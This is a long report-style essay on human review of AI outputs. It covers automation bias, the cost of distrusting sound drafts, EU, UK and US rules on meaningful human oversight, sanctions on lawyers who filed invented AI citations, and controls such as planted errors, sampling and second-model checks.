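Customers may forgive a company more easily when an algorithm makes the mistake. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested this in eight experiments. In one, students read about a glitch in an online survey system. About 64 per cent were willing to use the company again if an algorithm had caused the glitch, compared with 42 per cent if a person had.

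Srinivasan and Abi think people see an algorithm as less able than a person to form intentions, so they hold it less responsible and judge the brand less harshly. This leniency shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed more like a person. In the table, higher scores mean a more favourable view of the organisation.

| Error | Algorithm at fault | People at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter showed offensive posts | 4.76 | 4.20 |
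| The same, with a "machine learning" algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| A firm made bad investment decisions | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same, with a human-like algorithm | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| A university used the wrong test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| A university misjudged applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| A shop's stylist chose the wrong clothes | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| The same, after working with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

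Modern support chatbots use machine learning, talk with customers and often have human names. In the experiments, each of these features removed most or all of the leniency, so a company shouldn't expect much sympathy when its chatbot makes a mistake. When the task was judging people's personalities, participants were harsher on the university if an algorithm had made the mistake.

These experiments are also several years old, so participants had seen much less of generative AI than customers have now. Most participants read a short story about harm to other people, and someone who has lost money because of a chatbot may react differently.

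In an experiment by Srinivasan and Abi, 368 people read about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars, caused either by an algorithm or by employees. The company then promised either more human or more technological supervision. Le and Kunz summarize the finding more broadly, saying that human supervision makes people respond more negatively to AI errors. Stated that way, it appears to give companies a reason to hide their human reviewers.

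After an algorithm's error, people rated the brand at 4.13 if it promised more human supervision and 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision. No group read about a brand that promised no extra supervision, so the experiment can't show whether promising human supervision lowered the rating. The brand also promised the supervision only after the error, so the result doesn't apply directly to a bank whose analyst reviewed a faulty draft and missed the mistake.

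When employees had caused the fault, people instead rated human supervision higher, at 4.63 against 4.15 for technological supervision. They may prefer a remedy that seems to match the problem. Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error, though they acknowledge that it may be effective in fixing the algorithm. A firm that follows this advice should still keep the supervision.

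In other research, human oversight looks better for a company's reputation. Longoni and colleagues found that people who see one algorithm fail come to doubt others. According to Le and Kunz's summary, that effect disappeared when a human supervised the algorithm.

### Whether customers check

A customer who checks a chatbot's answer could catch an error that the company has missed. Blanchard and colleagues looked for evidence that this happens and found very little. Few studies have directly tested whether people doubt or check wrong answers from an organisation's own chatbot, and most of the relevant experiments used other tasks, such as quizzes or web searches.

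Customers probably do little to check what a company's chatbot tells them. Blanchard and colleagues cite research which found that people in cooperative conversations rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A customer who wants to change a flight is focused on doing that rather than on checking the chatbot's answers. The company's name on the chatbot may also reassure people, though researchers have barely studied this.

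Companies often warn that a chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that such general warnings change what people do. In one trial, the standard ChatGPT warning didn't change how much of its diagnostic advice medical students took.

Customer satisfaction scores are unlikely to reveal these errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between cars using either an AI search tool or ordinary search. Those with the AI tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. A company's satisfaction scores could therefore rise while its chatbot gave more customers wrong answers.

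An accurate model may not be enough either. In another study in the review, 1,298 members of the public tried to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios, some using AI models and others using their normal sources. When researchers tested the models alone, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than those using their normal sources. The models are now old, but the result is a reason not to use a model's test score to estimate how many customers will end up with the right answer.

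### The cost of rejecting good outputs

Daniel deletes the tool's drafts and writes each summary himself, so he never sends its errors to the credit committee, but his distrust costs the bank money too. Of the 40 drafts he deletes each quarter, 36 are sound. Writing a summary takes him 90 minutes. Checking a draft would take 70, and he would need another 90 to rewrite the one in ten that is faulty, for an average of 79 minutes per summary. He therefore loses 11 minutes on each summary, which comes to about seven hours, or £440, a quarter.

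The loss is small because the drafts are slow to check. If links to the accounts cut the check to ten minutes, Daniel would need only 19 minutes per summary with the tool, and his refusal to use it would waste 47 hours a quarter, at a cost of £2,840. Under-reliance becomes more expensive as tools become easier to check, so a manager who ignored Daniel's habit last year may have reason to deal with it now.

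He may also make more mistakes than he avoids. If 15 per cent of his own summaries are faulty, he sends the committee six faulty ones a quarter. Only 4 per cent of checked drafts are still faulty, so if he used those he would send fewer than two.

Distrust also makes people repeat each other's work. Suppose the credit committee stops believing the summaries and has a reviewer recheck all 200, at £70 each. The 100 that analysts had already checked contain four serious errors, and the 100 that nobody had checked contain ten. If the reviewer finds 60 per cent of the errors in each group, the bank pays about £1,170 per error found in the unchecked summaries and about £2,900 in the checked ones. If the bank had recorded which summaries its analysts had checked, it could have started with the unchecked ones and perhaps stopped there, saving £7,000.

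In medicine, refusing a good tool can lead to deaths. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the standard process. If that difference held elsewhere, a health service that screened 100,000 women and refused the tool would find about 140 fewer cancers.

It is much harder to say how common this failure is. Roytburg cites Anthropic research that found AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of software and mathematics tasks but was automating only about 33 per cent. Distrust might explain some of the gap, but so might legal limits, slow organisations and sensible caution about tasks AI does badly.

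Firms will tend to notice the errors staff miss more than the sound outputs staff discard. Deloitte's invented references led to a refund and newspaper stories, and Amazon can count the orders it loses in an outage, but no one reports it when an analyst deletes a sound draft. After a public mistake, a manager may therefore order staff to check everything. For the firm with 10,000 outputs and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, that would cost $40,000 and catch 30 errors worth $15,000 in total.

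## What law and professional rules demand of human reviewers

Firms often have a person review an AI system's output before a decision is made because the law gives them a reason to. A lender that uses a human reviewer may fall outside the strict rules on automated decisions, and a lawyer who signs a brief assures the judge that someone has looked into its claims. If the reviewer signs without checking, errors get through as they would with no reviewer, and the firm may also have broken the law or misled a court.

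Ruth's summary of the packaging company falls outside many of these rules. European and British law on automated decisions protects individuals, not companies, and the EU's AI Act treats credit assessment as high-risk only when it concerns individuals. If her applicant were a sole trader, or if the bank used a similar tool for mortgages, her signature could matter much more.

### When a score becomes the decision

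Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

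The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer. Guidelines from European data protection authorities rule out token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied a similar test to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to do.

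Later in 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Case C‑634/21* that a credit score is itself an automated decision when it plays a "determining role" in whether a lender grants a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that its customers made the actual decisions, but the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

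Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the number.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks where people took part in decisions but followed the score nearly every time. This reading is plausible, but the CJEU did not examine what any loan officer had done. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The ruling also concerned a score produced by a separate agency, so its reach is less certain when a bank builds its own scoring system.

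A lender that relies on its reviewers to keep it outside Article 22 probably won't have told applicants that an automated system makes the decision, explained the system's logic or given them a way to contest a refusal. If a regulator then finds that the review was a formality, the lender has breached several duties, perhaps for every applicant it has refused. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

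As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies unchanged. The European Commission proposed weakening it in 2025, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the idea. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October 2026, when the European Parliament had yet to agree its own.

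Britain rewrote its version of the EU rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The provisions took effect in February 2026 and let British firms automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A British lender with a token reviewer is therefore more likely to break the law by leaving out these safeguards than by automating the decision.

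### A loan officer who agrees 99.8 per cent of the time

Suppose a loan officer at a consumer lender receives 5,000 recommendations a month to approve or refuse applications. She accepts 99.8 per cent of them and typically spends eight seconds on each, so her reviews take about 11 hours a month. If a proper review took ten minutes, the same files would need more than 800 hours, full-time work for about five people.

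A regulator would be suspicious of a reviewer who reversed only ten of 5,000 recommendations, but no law sets a rate of agreement at which a review stops being meaningful. A fixed rate would also be a poor test. If 12 recommendations were wrong and she corrected ten of them, she found 83 per cent of the errors, but if 250 were wrong, she found at most 4 per cent. A lower rate of agreement wouldn't prove that she was careful either. If 250 were wrong and she reversed one recommendation in ten at random, she would correct about 25 errors and reverse about 475 sound recommendations.

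The regulator would want to know which way her ten changes went. Suppose 1,000 of the recommendations were to refuse a loan. If her only changes were to turn ten approvals into refusals, all 1,000 refusals stood, and her review did not help the applicants most likely to need protection from an automated decision.

The regulator would also consider what information she could see. Eight seconds may be enough to confirm that an applicant is under 18, but not to read three months of bank statements. If her screen shows only a score and a button, giving her more time would hardly help. She needs the application itself, and some idea of what the system gets wrong or leaves out.

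Her authority matters too. The lender's policy may let her reverse any recommendation, but she may have to write a page of reasons for each reversal and none for accepting, or her bonus may depend on clearing 250 files a day. The regulator could compare the policy with her targets, her training and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the system more often. He could also read the ten files she changed to see whether she had found a substantive problem or only corrected obvious typing errors.

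On the facts so far, the lender would probably struggle to call the review meaningful. It could have a defence if most applications were simple, something reliably picked out the difficult ones, and the reviewer spent proper time on those. It would need records to show this, because an average of eight seconds per file doesn't show how she divided her time.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. Under *Article 14*, as amended, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

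Deployers, the Act's name for organisations that use a system, have other duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, but they must still assign competent reviewers.

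*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it will satisfy Article 26. A chart can prove that the loan officer is assigned to review recommendations, but not that she has the time or skill to do it. If the logs record when she opened and accepted each file, they may show that she doesn't.

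In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on a loan officer's screen, but it can't change her targets. They also doubt that regulators can easily enforce the Act's requirement about awareness of the bias. An inspector can confirm that the warning exists, but not that she was thinking of it when she accepted a particular file. Even awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled physicians who had just completed 20 hours of AI training.

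For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

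The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development, so firms have little official guidance yet on how to show that their reviewers are effective.

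Some reviewers will wait even longer, because a type of system lawfully on the market before the new date has a grace period until its design changes significantly. A lender could keep using a scoring system from 2027 for years under this exception. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies to AI in general. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only take measures to support that knowledge.

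### Model risk in American banks

In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that banks lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. They asked banks to validate their models by examining the design, monitoring performance and comparing forecasts with what later happened. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get the model changed.

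The loan officer's review doesn't meet that standard, however carefully she reads. She sees one application at a time and might correct ten scores without anyone learning that the model marks down people who have recently moved house. A validator would compare thousands of scores with repayments and could find the pattern.

The 2011 guidance also treated overrides as evidence about the model. If staff override it often, or if their overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs work. A lender can check the results only when an officer approves someone the model would have refused, because it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

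In April 2026 the agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. It still covers validation and challenge, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism.

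The guidance therefore covers an American bank's statistical credit score but not a tool like Ruth's, which writes the summary around the score. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, and supervisors can still object to weak controls. But the exclusion is strange, because a credit committee might give the interest cover of 3.1 as much weight as the score, and the chatbot's errors are harder to measure.

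### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Judges regularly deal with people who signed AI output without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material, most often citations of cases that don't exist. By spring 2026 it had more than 1,000 entries, many involving people who represented themselves. The database leaves out false citations that no judge noticed or wrote about, so the true number of such filings must be higher.

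The duty these lawyers broke is much older than AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its factual and legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and asked it whether a case it had given him was real. A second lawyer signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but objected that they had failed to check the cases and had then stood by them after the court raised questions.

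In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 for drafting a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. He also fined two colleagues whose signatures were on it $1,000 each. Holding every signer responsible is a sensible response to diffusion of responsibility, because no signer can pass the duty to a colleague.

Some penalties have become more severe. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and reprimanded them publicly, saying that fines were not deterring others. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen false or misleading citations. The lawyers had refused to tell the court how they checked their citations.

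In June 2025 the English High Court considered a case in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The judges said the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent this, and that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had.

A judge can enforce this duty more easily than a regulator can assess the loan officer. She can look up a cited case in minutes, and if it doesn't exist, she hardly needs to know how long the lawyer spent on the brief. It is harder to show that a lawyer should have noticed what an AI tool left out. American lawyers generally must tell the court about a directly contrary ruling from a higher court if they know of one and the other side hasn't mentioned it. A lawyer who did none of the research may not know of such a ruling, and looking up every citation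 in the brief won't reveal it, so this is an omission error like Ruth's.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

All these rules assume that a competent person who tries can catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged that assumption in a 2022 paper on governments' use of algorithms. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they have two flaws.

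The first flaw is that people can't do what the policies ask. They defer to algorithms that are wrong and override ones that are right, and explanations don't reliably help. The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, although that person provides little protection. The policy makes the algorithm easier to adopt without making it safer, and leaves the reviewer in the moral crumple zone when it fails. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

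Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Such approval makes sense for a welfare office but is hard to imagine for a private lender.

One reply, made by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price in 2023, is that reviewers do more than catch errors. They may also be there to treat people with dignity, answer for the decision or slow things down. The GDPR right to contest a decision is a good example. An applicant might tell the loan officer that the missed payment on his record was his bank's mistake, so she doesn't have to spot the error among thousands of plausible recommendations. This seems a much better use of a human reviewer, though it helps only the applicants who complain.

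Green's first claim is also too broad for some office work. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas Ruth and the lawyers could have looked up the answer. When people in their position fail to check, the reason is more likely to be habit, incentives or lack of time than inability. His claim is stronger for the loan officer, who also has to make a prediction, and for noticing what an AI draft leaves out.

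Laux's position is closer to Green's. In earlier work on the AI Act, he accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or biased, and argues for institutions designed around distrust of them, in which other people check the overseers' work.

The Uber and SCHUFA rulings partly answer Green's second claim, since the judges did not treat a nominal human role as decisive. But this protection is slow. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to a regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Most people who are refused a loan will never know how long anyone spent on their application, so a lender with a token reviewer can go unchallenged for a long time.

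Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm, which is its most useful part. Article 26 will require the lender to choose a reviewer with competence, training and authority, but not to show that she finds errors. A rule like Green's would require the lender to show, before using the system, that its officers reverse wrong refusals more often than right ones. The officers might fail that test because they spend eight seconds on each file.

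## Controls that keep human checking effective

The lender whose officer spends eight seconds on each file doesn't have the staff to review everything properly. It has to decide which files should get a ten-minute review and make sure the reviewer has a good chance of finding an error in that time.

### Choosing what to check

A firm can rank outputs by how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could undo it. Staff then check all the highest-ranked outputs and a random sample of the rest. An internal meeting note ranks low because anyone can correct a mistake in it the next day. A loan approval ranks high because the bank may not get the money back once the customer has spent it.

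Suppose Ruth's bank produces 200 summaries each quarter, 40 for large loans and 160 for small ones. An undetected error costs an average of £50,000 on a large loan and £2,000 on a small one. One summary in ten is faulty in both groups. Analysts have time to check 100 summaries a quarter, and they catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones they check.

| How the bank picks files | Large loans checked | Small loans checked | Escaped errors | Expected loss |
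|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 | 14 | £162,400 |
| Large loans first | 40 | 60 | 14 | £104,800 |

Ranking the files costs almost nothing and cuts the expected loss by about a third. The same number of errors get through, so a bank that counted only errors would see no improvement.

Ranking fails when files end up in the wrong class. An analyst in a hurry may call a doubtful file routine, or the bank may rank by loan size and overlook a small loan with unusual terms. The random sample gives some protection, because it will show if the lower class has more serious errors than the bank assumed. Software should draw the sample, since analysts may pick the easy files.

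Firms can also let an AI tool choose what people check, but then people never see the errors it fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. If the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 would meet it by also reviewing some unflagged ones. If the AI flagged only 60 per cent of detectable errors, those numbers would fall to 17 and 25. The detection rates are assumed, but the results support keeping some ordinary review of unflagged cases.

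### How many clean outputs are enough

A firm can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below *p* if checkers find no errors in about 3/*p* randomly chosen outputs. To conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent, it needs 300 outputs with no errors. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 sound outputs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If checkers find one error among the 300, the firm can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent.

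The rule assumes that the checks catch every error. If checkers find only 60 per cent of errors, 300 clean outputs support an error rate below 1.7 per cent, and the firm needs 500 clean outputs to support a rate below 1 per cent. Checkers who never open the accounts will report a clean sample however many errors the tool makes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the rule to work out when a firm may stop checking. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but takes up ten hours if missed. At those figures, checking saves time only if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are wrong. To be confident that a tool is below that rate, the firm needs to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Ruth's bank would need almost two quarters to collect that many, and strictly it should restart the count whenever the developer changes the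 model.

If the bank is unsure of the error rate, it should probably err towards checking too much. With the same costs and an error rate of 10 per cent, a worker who thinks the tool is ten times better than it is saves herself about 12 minutes per draft, but Lijo calculates that the overall loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is loses only about seven minutes.

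### Answering before reading the draft

Ruth could work out the interest cover before she opens the draft, so that she doesn't start from its figures. Researchers call designs like this, which interrupt quick acceptance, cognitive forcing functions. They took the term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

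When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it at once, and 48 per cent of the time if a forcing design made them answer first, wait or click before seeing it. They picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time when they saw the suggestion at once and 27 per cent of the time with the forcing designs. People with no AI picked it 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking.

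Across all the meals, people did about equally well with and without the forcing designs, probably because the designs made them more reluctant to follow the AI's right suggestions as well as its wrong ones. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited somewhat more from them.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) shows that answering first can make people more interested in what the AI has to say, but not that it helps them notice errors. In this newer experiment, 130 people were given two puzzles, one of them the bat-and-ball problem. People without AI got 33 per cent right, people who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49 per cent, and people who could try each puzzle alone first got 67 per cent. Those who tried first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions. The benefit seems much larger than in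 the earlier work, but ChatGPT's answers were always right, so deferring to it was a good strategy.

Office work often involves documents too long for anyone to write out a full answer in advance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of prompt on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

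People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did reliably better than those who answered the "what if" question, but not reliably better than those with no prompt. A further analysis in the paper instead links the assumptions prompt to less accurate reviews. In that analysis, faulty drafts also appear easier to judge than sound ones, but the raw results show the opposite, so the researchers may have reversed the scores. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so a firm that chose prompts by asking its staff might pick the worse one.

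Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods with a positive record in experiments. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

The case for answering first is stronger at the bank than in most of these experiments because it takes so little extra time there. To check a ratio, Ruth has to look up two figures and divide them, whether she does so before or after opening the draft. She could also read the notes to the accounts first and list anything the committee should know, which might lead her to the broken loan terms on page 41. Reading the notes does take extra time, and a hurried analyst may enter a token figure or look at the draft first. The bank's software could hide the draft until she has entered her own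 ratios, but it can't ensure that she reads the notes.

### Quick sources, warnings and training

Making each check quicker may help more than making people think harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. Ruth's bank barely meets that condition, because checking a draft takes her only twenty minutes less than writing the summary herself.

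Lijo's model is another reason to make checking easier. In it, a sensible worker spends less time checking a tool as it improves, so about as many errors escape as before until the tool is good enough to need no checking. Quicker checking is worthwhile at lower error rates, so fewer errors escape. In his example, halving the time needed to find an error would roughly halve the share of drafts that go out with an error.

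If links from each figure to the accounts cut Ruth's check to ten minutes and she still found 60 per cent of the errors, the analysts could check all 200 summaries in about 33 hours. They now spend 117 hours checking 100. Eight errors would go undetected each quarter instead of 14. But Ruth could still approve a figure from the wrong year, and no link would lead her to the note on page 41.

General warnings take much less effort but are less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and count the beans or sweets in photographs of two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer or with the uncertain words highlighted, or saw hints instead of an answer.

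These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but mostly reduced reliance on right advice too. Only the disclaimer helped people tell the two apart, and only on the logic questions. A warning therefore has much the same effect as telling staff to trust the tool less. The hints also took people much longer to use.

Training alone looks like a weak safeguard, since faulty advice still misled the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It may help more if it covers how a particular tool fails, for example by mixing up years.

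### Planting known errors

A bank can find out how many errors its analysts miss by planting some of its own.

For years, airports have used software that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then shows the screener the result. Real weapons are rare, so this gives screeners more targets to find and regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of the planted items to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

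Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at a European airport found 88 per cent of the planted items. Other research has found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. These rates show that people can do well at searching for rare targets when someone regularly tests them. They don't show how much the testing contributed, or how many real weapons the same screeners would find.

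The researchers also had 51 screeners rate 600 of the test images. About 34 per cent looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. If screeners spotted every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be only about 82 per cent. Screeners might also learn to look for odd images instead of weapons.

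Much less evidence comes from offices. Wiles and colleagues built errors into the documents that managers reviewed, but the managers were taking part in a study rather than doing their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI developers measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers, and says no such test of the human reviewers is public.

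Leigh Coney has proposed a similar programme for banks, according to American Banker. He suggests that firms periodically put errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers find them and share anonymous results with the whole team. He also suggests that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, because high confidence with poor accuracy suggests complacency. His other proposals include rotating reviews between teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and occasionally bringing in outside experts. These ideas are reasonable, but Coney does not present them as trial results.

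Suppose Ruth's bank plants 20 errors in drafts over a quarter, and the analysts who check them find 12. Their estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. Twenty errors are enough to show whether the team is checking at all, but far too few to rank individual analysts.

The bank can use the catch rate for planted errors to estimate how many real errors analysts miss. If analysts catch 60 per cent of the planted errors and find six real ones in 100 drafts, those drafts probably contained about ten real errors (six divided by 0.6). This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If analysts catch only 40 per cent of real errors, the drafts contained 15. The bank should therefore copy its planted errors from real mistakes, and also plant omissions by deleting a sentence that the committee needs.

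The main drawback of planting errors is the care it takes. Somebody has to write the errors, keep a list and remove every one before the summary reaches the committee, or the bank will have added to the errors that get through. Staff may also see the tests as traps, especially if their manager uses the results to punish people.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Many managers will prefer the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, because software can record it automatically. But a low override rate, like the loan officer's ten reversals, can come from either careful or careless review. If reviewers never reject a sound output, the override rate is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so the two teams below have the same override rate.

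| Per 1,000 outputs | Good tool, careful team | Poor tool, careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Escaped errors | 1 | 171 |

Both managers see an override rate of 0.9 per cent. If each plants 20 errors in the AI's output, the first team will find about 18 and the second about one.

### Rules and tests

Software can do some of the checking. A simple rule could calculate the ratio of this year's profit to interest from the accounts and stop any draft whose ratio doesn't match. If five of a quarter's 20 faulty drafts mix up years, the rule could find all five without anyone opening a file. Another rule could search the accounts for words such as "breach" and "waiver" and prompt the analyst to confirm that the draft covers what it finds. That search might have caught the note on page 41.

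Rules take little effort to run and work the same way every time, but they find only the faults somebody thought of. They also fail if they rely on the same faulty software as the drafting tool to read the accounts. Analysts may come to treat a green tick for the ratios as approval of the whole summary, which is another case of automation complacency.

A firm can also keep a set of old files with known answers and run the tool on them whenever the model or prompt changes. Ruth's bank changed both in February. A test set that included accounts laid out like the packaging company's could have shown whether the tool was still mixing up years. Since a developer can change a rented model without telling anyone, the bank should also run the tests on a schedule. If the tool makes no errors on 50 test files, the sampling rule supports an error rate below about 6 per cent, but only for work that resembles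 those files.

### A second model

A second AI model can read the whole draft and look for faults that nobody wrote a rule for. Two checkers, human or AI, that each find 60 of 100 errors will together find 84 if their misses are independent.

Now suppose that 30 of the errors are ones neither checker can find, perhaps because they are all omissions. Each still finds 60 of the other 70, or about 86 per cent. If their misses are independent within that group, both miss about 1.4 of the 70. Together they find 69 of the 100 errors and miss 31, almost twice as many as in the simple calculation. The second checker finds nine errors that the first missed, instead of 24.

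Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built them. A model that marked other models' answers also overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted the mistakes they shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make the same errors, so adding the second brought only small gains.

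A second model can still catch errors that the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, so the benefit came from using different systems. The systems date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

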